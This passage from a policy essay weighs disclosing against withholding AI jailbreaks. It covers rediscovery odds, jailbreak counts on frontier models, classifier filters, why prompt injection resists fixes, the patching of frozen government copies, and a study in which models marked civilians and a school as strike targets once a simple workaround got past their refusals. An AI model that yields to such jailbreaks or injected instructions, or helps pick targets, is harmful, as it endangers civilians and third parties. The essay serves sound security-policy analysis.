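Ozment's count disproves the claim that rediscovery is negligible, but it doesn't satisfy Rescorla's condition. With p at 7.7%, secret attacks would still have to be 12 times as damaging as public ones. The figure covers only the time Microsoft took to prepare each fix, so the chance of rediscovery over a flaw's whole life must be higher. But it counts only people who reported flaws to Microsoft, while p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers one.

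A better reply to Rescorla today is that P has probably fallen, because many phones and browsers now update themselves. If the fix works, P could be close to zero for an AI model hosted by its developer, who can change the model for every user before anyone publishes the flaw.

### Adding up the risk over years and teams

A small yearly risk becomes a large one if an agency holds a flaw for long enough. If the chance of rediscovery is r each year, the chance that it happens at least once in t years is

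1 − (1 − r)^t

If the chance that someone else finds a secret flaw is 5.7% a year, the total chance is about 16% after three years and 25% after five, roughly the time the NSA reportedly held EternalBlue. At the 13.5% a year implied by RAND's figure for the average life of a flaw, it is about 35% after three years and 52% after five.

The same reasoning works for the number of people searching. If N teams each have a chance p of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds is

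1 − (1 − p)^N

If fifty teams each have an independent 5% chance of finding a flaw, there is about a 92% chance that at least one will find it, so a flaw that is hard for any one team to find can still be very unlikely to stay secret.

Both formulas assume independence, meaning that one team's or one year's result doesn't change the odds for the next. This assumption is often wrong. Suppose all 50 teams run the same tool and it gives them all the same result. The chance that at least one team finds the flaw is then 5%, not 92%.

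Independence can also fail in a way that makes a secret flaw more likely to be found by someone else. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, so that each team has a 10% chance of finding them, and no team can find the other half. The average is still 5%. But a flaw that somebody has already found must be one of the easy ones, and the chance that at least one of 50 other teams finds it is more than 99%. An agency that estimates its risk from the average flaw will therefore be far too confident that its own flaws will stay secret.

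The risk that someone else will find a flaw also changes from year to year, so a long period without a discovery is weak evidence that the next year will pass without one. Heartbleed went unnoticed for years before its two discoveries. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that many people start searching a piece of code as soon as someone publishes a flaw in it, and that a hint can be enough for an expert to find a flaw.

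### How quickly testers break AI models

The available evidence on AI models is about how fast people find jailbreaks, not how often different people find the same one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The Decoder reported that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

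Six hours is very short by software standards. In RAND's data, building a working exploit took a median of 22 days after someone had found the flaw.

Some models now take longer to jailbreak. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours in six months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which may well be the same comparison. But testers had broken every system Davies described, and this apparently continued with OpenAI's next model. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's own documentation records that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

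The best count of jailbreaks comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI. In July 2026, the team tested combinations of 67 mostly public techniques on four leading models, with 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

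xAI's Grok 4.5 had 63 universal jailbreaks among the random combinations and 385 among the expert's. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 18 and 231. For someone with FAR.AI's tools, finding one by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. These counts are probably too low, because the automated graders missed nearly a quarter of the successes that human graders recognised. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

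The FAR.AI test found no universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't mean they have none. It also found none in GPT-5.5, which the UK institute had broken in six hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that someone has since found a universal jailbreak that gets help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, not ones that adapt to the model's responses, so their results show little more than resistance to common attacks.

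### When two jailbreaks count as the same

Grok's results show why rediscoveries are hard to count. The FAR.AI techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If 6.3% of these combinations work, as in the random sample, Grok has over six million universal jailbreaks of this type alone. Two people who each try 1,000 random combinations will almost certainly both find some that work, but will almost certainly have none in common. The rediscovery rate is therefore close to zero if each combination counts as a separate flaw, and close to 100% if they all count as one.

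Counting only identically worded jailbreaks as the same flaw gives a rediscovery rate near zero. That rate is useless for policy because an attacker doesn't care whether someone else has used the same words.

Another option is to count two jailbreaks as the same if they exploit the same weakness, so that one repair would stop both. This is closest to the software studies. Herr and colleagues, for example, count closely related flaws as rediscoveries if they are functionally identical. Some evidence suggests that jailbreakers converge in this way. Timm and colleagues found that the expert did best in the same fields where random search did best (a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten pairs of model and field), and concluded that expertise made attacks on the same weak points more effective. But a correlation between success rates can't establish that one repair would stop both sets of attacks,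 and it is often hard to tell where one weakness in a neural network ends and the next begins.

The broadest option is to count any jailbreak that gets the same forbidden help as a rediscovery. This is usually the right option for someone deciding whether to keep a jailbreak secret. Suppose an intelligence service has a jailbreak that makes a rival army's chatbot reveal its confidential instructions. If another service can get the same instructions with a different jailbreak, the first service has no exclusive advantage.

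Someone deciding whether to report a jailbreak has to consider both the weakness it exploits and the effect it has. If many other jailbreaks have the same effect, fixing one may do little to hinder attackers. Ablon and Bogart made this point about software, arguing that disclosing a flaw gives the public only modest protection if another usually exists. A large supply of jailbreaks therefore weakens both the case for secrecy and the case for disclosure. The decision about any single jailbreak matters less than people on either side tend to assume, at least for models as poorly defended as Grok 4.5.

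The old argument is stronger for a well-defended model. If a universal jailbreak takes a skilled team hours or days to find, fewer people will have one, and each report removes a rarer flaw. How rare is unknown, because none of these tests measured rediscovery. Measuring it would require agreeing on which jailbreaks count as the same, then giving separate teams the same model, preventing contact between them, and comparing what they found.

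### When AI does the searching

The RAND and Harvard data predate AI models that can find flaws on their own. That ability has since spread quickly. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted in May that the UK institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and that GPT-5.5 is generally available. It also cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well but needed more help from its user.

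This greatly increases the number of capable searchers. If each has only a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of ten searchers will find it, and a more than 99% chance that at least one of 500 will. Many searchers will be using the same few models, so their results won't be independent and the true figure will be lower. But shared tools also make it more likely that two people who find something will find the same thing, which was the first cause of rediscovery on Ozment's list.

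AI also undermines one explanation for RAND's low figure. Ablon and Bogart suggested that private exploit developers and public bug hunters found few of the same flaws because they searched differently. Developers often read code, while bug hunters often used automated tools. Ablon and Bogart advised developers to look in the most complex code, which one researcher called "the most annoying", because others avoid it. But a model can read tedious code as easily as any other code, so 6.9 years is probably too optimistic an estimate of how long a flaw that an agency finds today will stay secret.

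It is hard to say how much too optimistic this is. Two models with equal scores on a test may still find different flaws, so the comparison with Mythos is only indirect evidence about rediscovery. Running several models over the same code and comparing the flaws they find would give better evidence. The American board reviews a retained flaw once a year, and a much better model can come out well before the next review. An agency that waits for that review may learn from an attack that someone else has found the flaw.

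## Whether a model can be patched

Reporting a flaw protects people only if someone can fix it. In ordinary software, a programmer replaces the faulty code and sends out an update, which customers can usually install without losing anything.

A language model's answers come from billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and the numbers behind a forbidden answer also produce useful ones, so there is no faulty line of code to replace. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the Washington policy group ARI, illustrates the difficulty with a model that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. The model learns a boundary between the two from examples, and some odd pictures will always fall on the wrong side. More examples improve the boundary, but nobody can collect an example of everything. In a footnote to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic concedes that software flaws are generally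 easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

### The available remedies

A developer who learns of a jailbreak can retrain the model, add or retrain a filter, restrict who may use the model, or withdraw it.

| Remedy | Speed | Reach | Wrongly refused requests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch, for comparison | Days to months | Everyone who installs it | Usually none | Other flaws in the program |
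| Retraining the model | Usually weeks or longer | Users of the new version | Can rise on any sensitive subject | Inputs unlike the training examples; old copies |
| New or retrained filter | Days to weeks | All traffic that passes through it | Rise as the filter gets broader | Variants it misses; copies that run without it |
| Restricted access | Days, if the developer can check who users are | Everyone outside the approved group | Every request from people shut out | Misuse by approved users |
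| Withdrawal | Hours | Every copy the developer controls | Every request | Other people's copies; rival models |

Researchers use the term unlearning for retraining a model to remove dangerous knowledge. If it fully worked, it may be the closest thing to a real repair, because a jailbreak would have none of that knowledge to release. ARI reports, however, that current methods leave some of the knowledge behind, remain open to attack and make the model worse at other things.

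Filters are quicker to change because they are separate from the model. For example, the US government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, after Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it had to suspend the model for everyone. By June 30 it had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and users got the model back the next day.

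The new filter also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to an older model, so these users got a weaker answer instead of none. The suspension was far worse for users and may have done little for security. According to Anthropic, several less capable models, including rivals' models, could find the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but withdrawing one model indeed doesn't stop an attacker who can get the same help from another.

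A developer can also make an existing filter stricter. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that the filter blocks even though they are probably harmless, in case it has misclassified them. With a wider margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter is more likely to reach only harmless material. Fable 5 had a wider margin than Anthropic's earlier models, and it blocked a large share of low-risk security work that the company would have preferred to allow. In biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company expected many false alarms at launch and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. On a military network, a false alarm might block a medic asking how to treat nerve-agent poisoning.

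### How long a fix takes

Google thinks jailbreak reports belong in a slower process than bug reports. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) told users to report harmful content through the feedback button in Google's products. The button records details, such as the model version, that staff need for "long-term, model-wide safety training". Google's bounty programme therefore excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections on their own. It does pay up to $20,000 for attacks that leak or alter a victim's data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

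Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree that the fixes need long-term work. They say some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

Good experimental evidence supports this. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used six types of jailbreak to attack three language models that had a filter on incoming requests. For each type, another model wrote 1,000 imitations of one successful example, and the researchers retrained the filter on these and on harmless requests. Afterwards, new attacks of the same types succeeded 99.6% less often on average, and altered versions that the filter had not been trained on succeeded 93.6% less often. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

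This is encouraging for anyone considering reporting a jailbreak, since a single report could be enough to block most similar attacks. But the models are now old, and the altered attacks came from the researchers rather than from people looking for gaps in the new filter. A patient attacker could also still succeed after a 93.6% reduction. If an attack that used to work half the time now works about 3% of the time, someone who can make 50 independent attempts still has roughly an 80% chance of at least one success, unless the developer notices the failures and closes the account.

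Google and its critics are partly talking about different remedies. Retraining a whole model is slow, as Google says, but Peng and colleagues retrained only a filter. Some jailbreaks may also resist a quick filter because they exploit something the model needs for legitimate work. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for such cases by letting a reviewer raise the rating if no fix is likely soon.

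Still, a slow repair is a poor reason to turn reports away, because the work can't start until the developer knows about the problem. Google's argument also fits its own model poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two models that broke cheaply in tests by FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, while breaking either of the others in the same way would cost an estimated $14,000 or more. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that every weakness in the test belonged to a known class, and that other developers already run defences against those classes. If so, much of the gap between models comes from how much their developers have spent on filters.

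### Prompt injection may never have a complete fix

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, is more pessimistic about prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by its technical director for platforms research, David C, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a form that expects something like a name, and the database carries it out. Programmers fixed the cause by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database cannot confuse them. The attack is now rare on websites.

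The same fix doesn't work for a language model, because its instructions and the documents it reads arrive through the same channel. Developers can mark the document and train the model to respect the marks, but this only makes an attack less likely to succeed. David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever properly fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

David C also warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, one defence that searched for patterns in the text stopped repeats of a known attack well, but lost much more of its effect against altered versions than the retrained filter did.

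The NCSC advises limiting the damage instead. If a model is reading an email from a stranger, it should have no more power than the operator would give that stranger. An ordinary program outside the model can enforce this limit, so the limit holds however the attacker phrases the injection. It also makes the assistant less useful, since a user may want it to read the email and then update a case file.

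The operator controls those permissions, which affects whom a finder should tell. Someone who finds that a ministry's assistant leaks files when it reads a planted document should usually tell the ministry as well as the company that built the model, if the aim is to get the flaw fixed. The company can probably make the attack harder, but the ministry can remove the assistant's access to the files, perhaps the same day.

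### Anthropic's January 2026 test

The best evidence that filters can hold up against determined attackers comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described filters that guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version went through an estimated 4,720 hours of attacks, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It checked requests and answers separately, and attackers later found ways to make each look harmless on its own. The new version checks the answer together with the request.

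To save money, a detector that uses very little compute first checks the model's internal activity while the model writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the system blocks or allows those exchanges based on the two scores combined. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 version. For a service with a million requests a day, that is 500 refusals instead of 3,800.

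Testers then tried to find one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious flaw, an attack that took 30 hours to find and worked on more than five of the eight questions. No attack worked on all eight, so Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak.

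That result depends on a strict definition of a universal jailbreak. Elsewhere in the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues define it as one that works on a majority of the target questions in a field. The serious flaw worked on a majority, so by that definition the testers found a universal jailbreak.

The count is also too small to prove much about improvement. Testers had found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts on the older type of system. At the same rate, they would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. This assumes that each attempt has the same small chance of success, which is only roughly true. The drop in wrongly refused requests is much better established than the drop in flaws.

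A footnote in the paper, about an intermediate version that Anthropic had tested in the same way, is more worrying. The bounty hunters found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions in that version either, but expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. So a bounty programme can easily miss jailbreaks that a better-equipped team would find, and an intelligence service is likely to be such a team.

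Later tests supported this. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its testers needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 that spring. CNAS reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic still said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so the institute's jailbreak was presumably narrower.

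None of this directly refutes the January result, because the models and often the subjects were different. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak elicited help with cyberattacks, which is harder to filter than help with nerve gas because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. But the January figure of 1,736 hours is a poor guide to how long a filter will last against an opponent with automated tools.

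Filters also help in a way that a count of jailbreaks misses, because getting past them often makes the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. A successful attacker may therefore get help from a noticeably worse model, although the difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find one that weakens the model less.

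### Whether flaws are sparse or dense

Even a perfect fix does little to stop an attacker who has many other ways in. Software experts have long debated this problem. Ross Anderson, a security engineer, used reliability models to argue that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours the attacker, and Rescorla cited this work. In 2014 the question entered the dispute over government stockpiles of software flaws.

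That May, Schneier on Security's *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* asked whether software flaws are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each fix makes everyone safer. If they are plentiful, the United States and China will mostly find different ones, and fixing those the United States finds will hardly slow China down. Bruce Schneier thought they were plentiful but still wanted the government to disclose nearly all of them. His reasons were that some flaws are much easier to find than others, so two searchers often find the same one, and that tools can remove entire classes of flaw at once.

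In *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2014, Dan Geer noted that removing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, while removing one out of six thousand "has no detectable value". Geer was then security chief at a fund that invests for US intelligence agencies.

A small calculation makes the difference clear. Suppose a model has M jailbreaks, and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker finds none is

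0.95^M

If there are two jailbreaks, the chance that the attacker finds none is about 90%, and removing one raises it to 95%. If there are 100, the chance is about 0.59%, and removing one raises it to about 0.62%. In general, removing one of M jailbreaks raises the chance by 0.05 × 0.95^(M−1), which is 4.75 percentage points when M is 2 and 0.03 points when M is 100.

Fixing a whole class of jailbreaks at once can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. If 90 of the 100 jailbreaks exploit the same weakness and one repair stops them all, ten are left, and the chance that the attacker finds none rises from 0.6% to 60%. Even an imperfect repair can do better than this if it covers all 100. Suppose a filter reduced the attacker's chance with each jailbreak by 93.6%, the average reduction that Peng and colleagues measured for altered attacks. Each chance would fall from 5% to 0.32%, and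 the chance that the attacker finds none would be about 73%.

The formula also gives a reason to keep fixing single flaws. When there are 100 jailbreaks, the first fix gains almost nothing, but going from ten to nine gains about three percentage points. Geer's remark is therefore true of one fix in isolation but much less true of a steady programme of fixes. The programme only helps if the total falls, though, and a developer who releases a new model every few months may be adding jailbreaks as fast as outsiders report them.

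Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) offered a third answer for software. It argued that flaws are sparse within one well-studied program, so fixing them there helps, but that there is an enormous amount of code and people keep writing more. The same seems true of AI models. Jailbreaks may be fairly rare in the best-defended models, but they are clearly common in the worst-defended ones, and an attacker who wants weapons advice can use those instead.

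Not every attacker can switch to another model. Someone who wants to plant instructions in a ministry's files, or get past a particular border camera, has to beat the system that the ministry or border force uses. Flaws in other companies' models help only if they also work on that system. Repairing a state system can therefore matter a good deal to people trying to get around it, even if the same repair does almost nothing to keep dangerous advice from criminals.

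### Who receives the fix

A hosted chatbot is the easiest to patch, since the developer can update it for everyone at once. Delays are still possible because developers also sell access through other companies. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it started with its own services and promised to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible.

The government version of a model may be a separate product from the public one. Vincent describes the models on GenAI.mil as approved versions, and the Pentagon calls its ChatGPT "tailored to warfighter needs". A filter that OpenAI adds to the public ChatGPT might not run on the military one, and the Pentagon may not want a filter that blocks more questions about weapons.

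Approval can also slow down changes. The Pentagon's clearance levels build on FedRAMP, the federal approval scheme for cloud services, which has lighter requirements for routine maintenance, such as patching, than for significant changes. It isn't obvious whether retraining a model counts as maintenance or as a significant change, since it can alter the model's answers on any subject. If reviewers have approved one frozen version, a new filter outside the model is probably easier to get approved than a new model. But some filters only work with a particular model. The low-compute detector in Anthropic's January system was trained on the internal activity of the model it protects, so a ministry with an older version would need a detector trained for that version.

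This delay complicates coordinated disclosure. If a developer fixes the public service in a week and the finder then publishes, everyone can read about a jailbreak that may still work on the government's frozen copy. To protect that copy, the finder has to wait until the slowest operator has the fix, and may have no way of knowing when that is.

On an isolated network, such as the secret ones to which the Pentagon plans to extend these models, someone has to bring in each update from outside. The developer also can't see the traffic unless the operator shares it, so it can't spot and respond to new attacks as Peng and colleagues propose. Isolation keeps outsiders from typing prompts into the model. The remaining danger comes from the operator's own staff and from incoming documents that contain hidden instructions.

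Open-weight models are the hardest to fix because the developer can't update existing copies, so each operator has to put a filter around its own. Davies reports that open-weight models are also 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. If a police force runs an open-weight model, only the police force can fix the system that affects the public, and only if it chooses to. An operator with full control of its system can still fail to fix it, as happened with the first patch for Wallbleed, a leak in China's internet censorship system.

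### Whether the rules of software disclosure carry over

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, warned against assuming that AI researchers could adopt the disclosure rules of computer security. They asked whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on how likely attackers are to get the knowledge anyway, and on whether defenders can find and spread a fix.

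Ordinary software does well on these tests. Attackers often find the same flaws that researchers do, and a patch usually takes weeks to make, fully removes the flaw, and reaches most users through automatic updates. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that nobody can assume the same is true of AI research. Some harmful uses of AI exploit people and institutions, which no company can change quickly. If a program writes convincing fake news, for instance, the weakness is in how readers judge what they read.

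The warning was about research papers and came before public chatbots, so jailbreaks are a slightly different case. Later evidence supports part of the warning. A filter can be ready in days or weeks, about as fast as a software patch, and on a hosted service it reaches users faster than a patch does. But it rarely removes the weakness completely, and it may never reach a frozen or open-weight copy.

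Later writers have disagreed about how much of the existing system for reporting software flaws is worth keeping. *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls the attempt to adapt existing reporting processes to AI security "doomed to fail", partly because it is often unclear who owns a flaw. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) disagrees and proposes a standard report modelled on software practice. One addition accounts for a difference between AI models and other software. A model may give a harmful answer only some of the time, so a report should include how often it does.

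Experience with filters supports the Stanford proposal for hosted models, where private reports clearly lead to fixes. But the last step of coordinated disclosure, publishing the details, carries over badly from software to models. Once software has been patched, publication mostly endangers people who haven't installed the patch. Publishing a jailbreak after a filter update puts every user at risk, because attackers can use the details to develop variants that the filter is less likely to catch. A finder can reduce this risk by testing variants against the new filter before publishing and, if some still work, publishing the result without the method.

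## Who is harmed by disclosure and who by secrecy

The advice to get a flaw fixed before publishing it is good if the fix helps the people the finder wants to protect, as a fix to Windows nearly always does. But fixing a flaw in a police force's AI model may help the police and harm the people they watch, or it may do the opposite.

Six groups have something at stake: the developer, the operator, rival states, the people the system is used on, ordinary users who use the same model for homework or programming, and third parties. The third parties may never have used a chatbot, but someone misusing the model could hurt them, for instance with a weapon built on its advice.

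The table shows how each group tends to fare if the finder is an outsider and other people could find the same flaw.

| | Publish everything | Tell the developer | Tell only the operator | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Can evade the system or contest it in public, but officials can use a jailbreak against them | Gain if the fix restrains officials, lose if it closes a way to evade the system | Much the same, except that the operator may keep a jailbreak its staff find useful | Keep any way to evade the system, but face any official who has found a jailbreak |
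| Ordinary users | Face attacks until a fix arrives | Get the fix, and probably a few more wrongly refused requests | Get no fix unless the operator passes the report on | Face attacks if someone else finds the flaw |
| Third parties | Face the most danger, at least until a fix | Gain the most, if the fix works | Gain only if the misuser depends on the operator's copy | Face danger if a misuser finds the flaw |
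| Developer | Bad publicity and a hurried repair | Time for a quiet repair, and a chance to play the flaw down | Doesn't learn of the flaw | Doesn't learn of the flaw |
| Operator | Has to react at the same moment as attackers | Gets a fix if the developer supplies one | Can protect itself and decide who else learns | Stays open to attack, unless it already knows |
| Rival states | Get a free exploit, and a warning about their own copies | Lose the flaw if they had it | Can still use the flaw elsewhere, and may become targets | Keep the flaw if they have it |

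Only publishing a jailbreak informs the people the AI is used on, who often have the most to lose. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that militaries now use AI in deciding whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh harm to civilians. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) says that language models helped to identify and rank targets in Iran, and that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover international law or military decisions. A family living next to a target can do little with a published jailbreak, but a journalist or a court might be able to use it.

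Jailbreaks already endanger third parties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and explosives. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* argues that all frontier models will eventually contain enough knowledge to give terrorists meaningful help, so safeguards will have to keep terrorists from getting it. Third parties have the strongest interest in jailbreaks being reported privately to the developer.

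The developer isn't a neutral recipient of a jailbreak report, though. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to boast of surviving outside tests, which gives them a reason to understate how serious a jailbreak is. A written record of the flaw could also help someone sue the developer.

Telling only the operator can be the worst choice for everyone else, even though it looks cautious. An operator with its own hackers can protect its copy of the model, say nothing to the developer, and use the flaw against other people who run the model. The finder has then unintentionally added to a government's stockpile of flaws.

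### Whom the safeguard restrains

Some safeguards, such as a model's refusal to explain nerve agents, protect the public from people who would misuse the model. Others protect the operator from the public. For example, a border agency may train its document checker to ignore instructions hidden in an applicant's papers, and a censor may train a filter to catch reworded criticism. Some safeguards restrain the operator's own staff, such as a police chatbot's refusal to compile a file on an officer's neighbour.

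Who gains from secrecy depends on which of these safeguards the exploit defeats. Readers benefit when a gap in the censor's filter stays secret. But keeping a way around the police chatbot's refusal secret helps any officer who has also found it and harms the person in the file. An activist who withholds that jailbreak to avoid helping the police may therefore help the officers who already know it.

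For some military uses, there is hardly any safeguard to get around. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested whether commercial models would help to pick targets. The company, an independent evaluator, tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). There were three exercises:

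- Models marked targets in drone images, mostly computer-generated, of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The scene contained soldiers and armoured vehicles, but also civilians, journalists and ambulances.
- Models surveyed a battlefield by drone and reported whether they could see people. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the model then saw the result.
- Models marked and ranked targets in real satellite images of Minab, in Iran, where a primary school stands next to a military complex. A US strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

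No filter blocked any request. The models rarely refused, and when they did, a simple workaround almost always succeeded. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or too badly hurt to fight, and many marked the school. Most continued the survey after seeing casualties.

*You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 marked at least one target 71% of the time. With the workaround, the rate rose from 36% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 6% to 92% for GPT-6 Astra. A marked target could be a tank as well as an ambulance, so these rates measure compliance rather than war crimes.

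A jailbreak would have added fairly little to what Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 already did without one. GPT-6 Astra refused, but its refusal gave almost no protection against anyone who knew the workaround. Vals AI published the workaround, and doing so probably caused no harm because it is so simple that others would soon have found it.

Vals AI did not measure accuracy, compliance with the laws of war, or performance in real US military work. The models typically refuse to decide whether to strike, so Vals AI asked them only for the information that leads up to that decision. The study is better evidence of what an armed group could get from a commercial service than of what a soldier gets from a military version.

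### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was about whether a developer may restrain a military operator at all. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil in autumn 2025 and told Anthropic to drop all its limits on use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

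Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said the department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contract terms and could not see what the department typed. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a monitor that scored the risk of each request, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. An officer who wanted to break one of the terms would have needed a jailbreak only if Claude Gov's training made it refuse.

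If an officer did find such a jailbreak, colleagues who wanted the forbidden help would have good reason to keep it secret, and Anthropic could not discover it from the traffic. If an outsider reported it, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, because it can't alter a model already on the department's systems. But the department tests each new model before approving it, so it could reject the replacement and keep the old model, jailbreak included. In that case, the report would not help the people the safeguard was meant to protect.

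A fix might also expose the developer to legal risk. The department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The California court struck down one label on August 27, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

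The majority held that the law can apply to a developer with no bad motive, and that the developer shapes the model's behaviour by training each new version, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That reading might cover a company that trained away a jailbreak soldiers relied on, although the case wasn't about jailbreaks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and thought the law covered only deceptive subversion. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Department of War's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

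The Pentagon does want safeguards that restrain other people. Emil Michael, its technology chief, wrote the memorandum that justified the action against Anthropic. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Michael also called on companies to be careful about their models' potential as weapons. These positions are compatible if a safeguard is supposed to stop everyone except the operator. If someone reports a jailbreak to an operator with this view, the operator will probably be more interested in stopping outsiders from using it than in stopping its own staff.

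### Whether other people share the flaw

A flaw in a system that only one ministry runs mainly affects the ministry and the people it deals with. If the public uses the same model, the flaw also puts ordinary users and third parties at risk, and they usually far outnumber those affected through the ministry.

Government agencies sometimes use the same model as the public. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Until then, a jailbreak that worked on the public's Claude would presumably have worked on the CDC's too, and a single fix would have worked for both. Claude Gov is a separate model, so jailbreaks and fixes for the public's Claude may not carry over to it.

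A jailbreak can also transfer to models from other companies. In the survey *SoK* (2026), the attack that transferred best worked on other models about 43% of the time on average. If a jailbreak had a 43% chance of working on each of three other companies' models, independently, the chance that it worked on at least one would be

1 − 0.57³ ≈ 81%

Most attacks transfer less well than that, and results for different models are unlikely to be independent. Still, a strong jailbreak that has been tested on only one model may work on others. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) notes that jailbreaks can carry over from open models to closed ones, so a ministry's private system may share a flaw with a model that anyone can download.

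When a flaw also affects other developers' models, telling one developer is not enough. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that the secrecy agreements in bounty programmes do not clearly permit the finder to tell the others.

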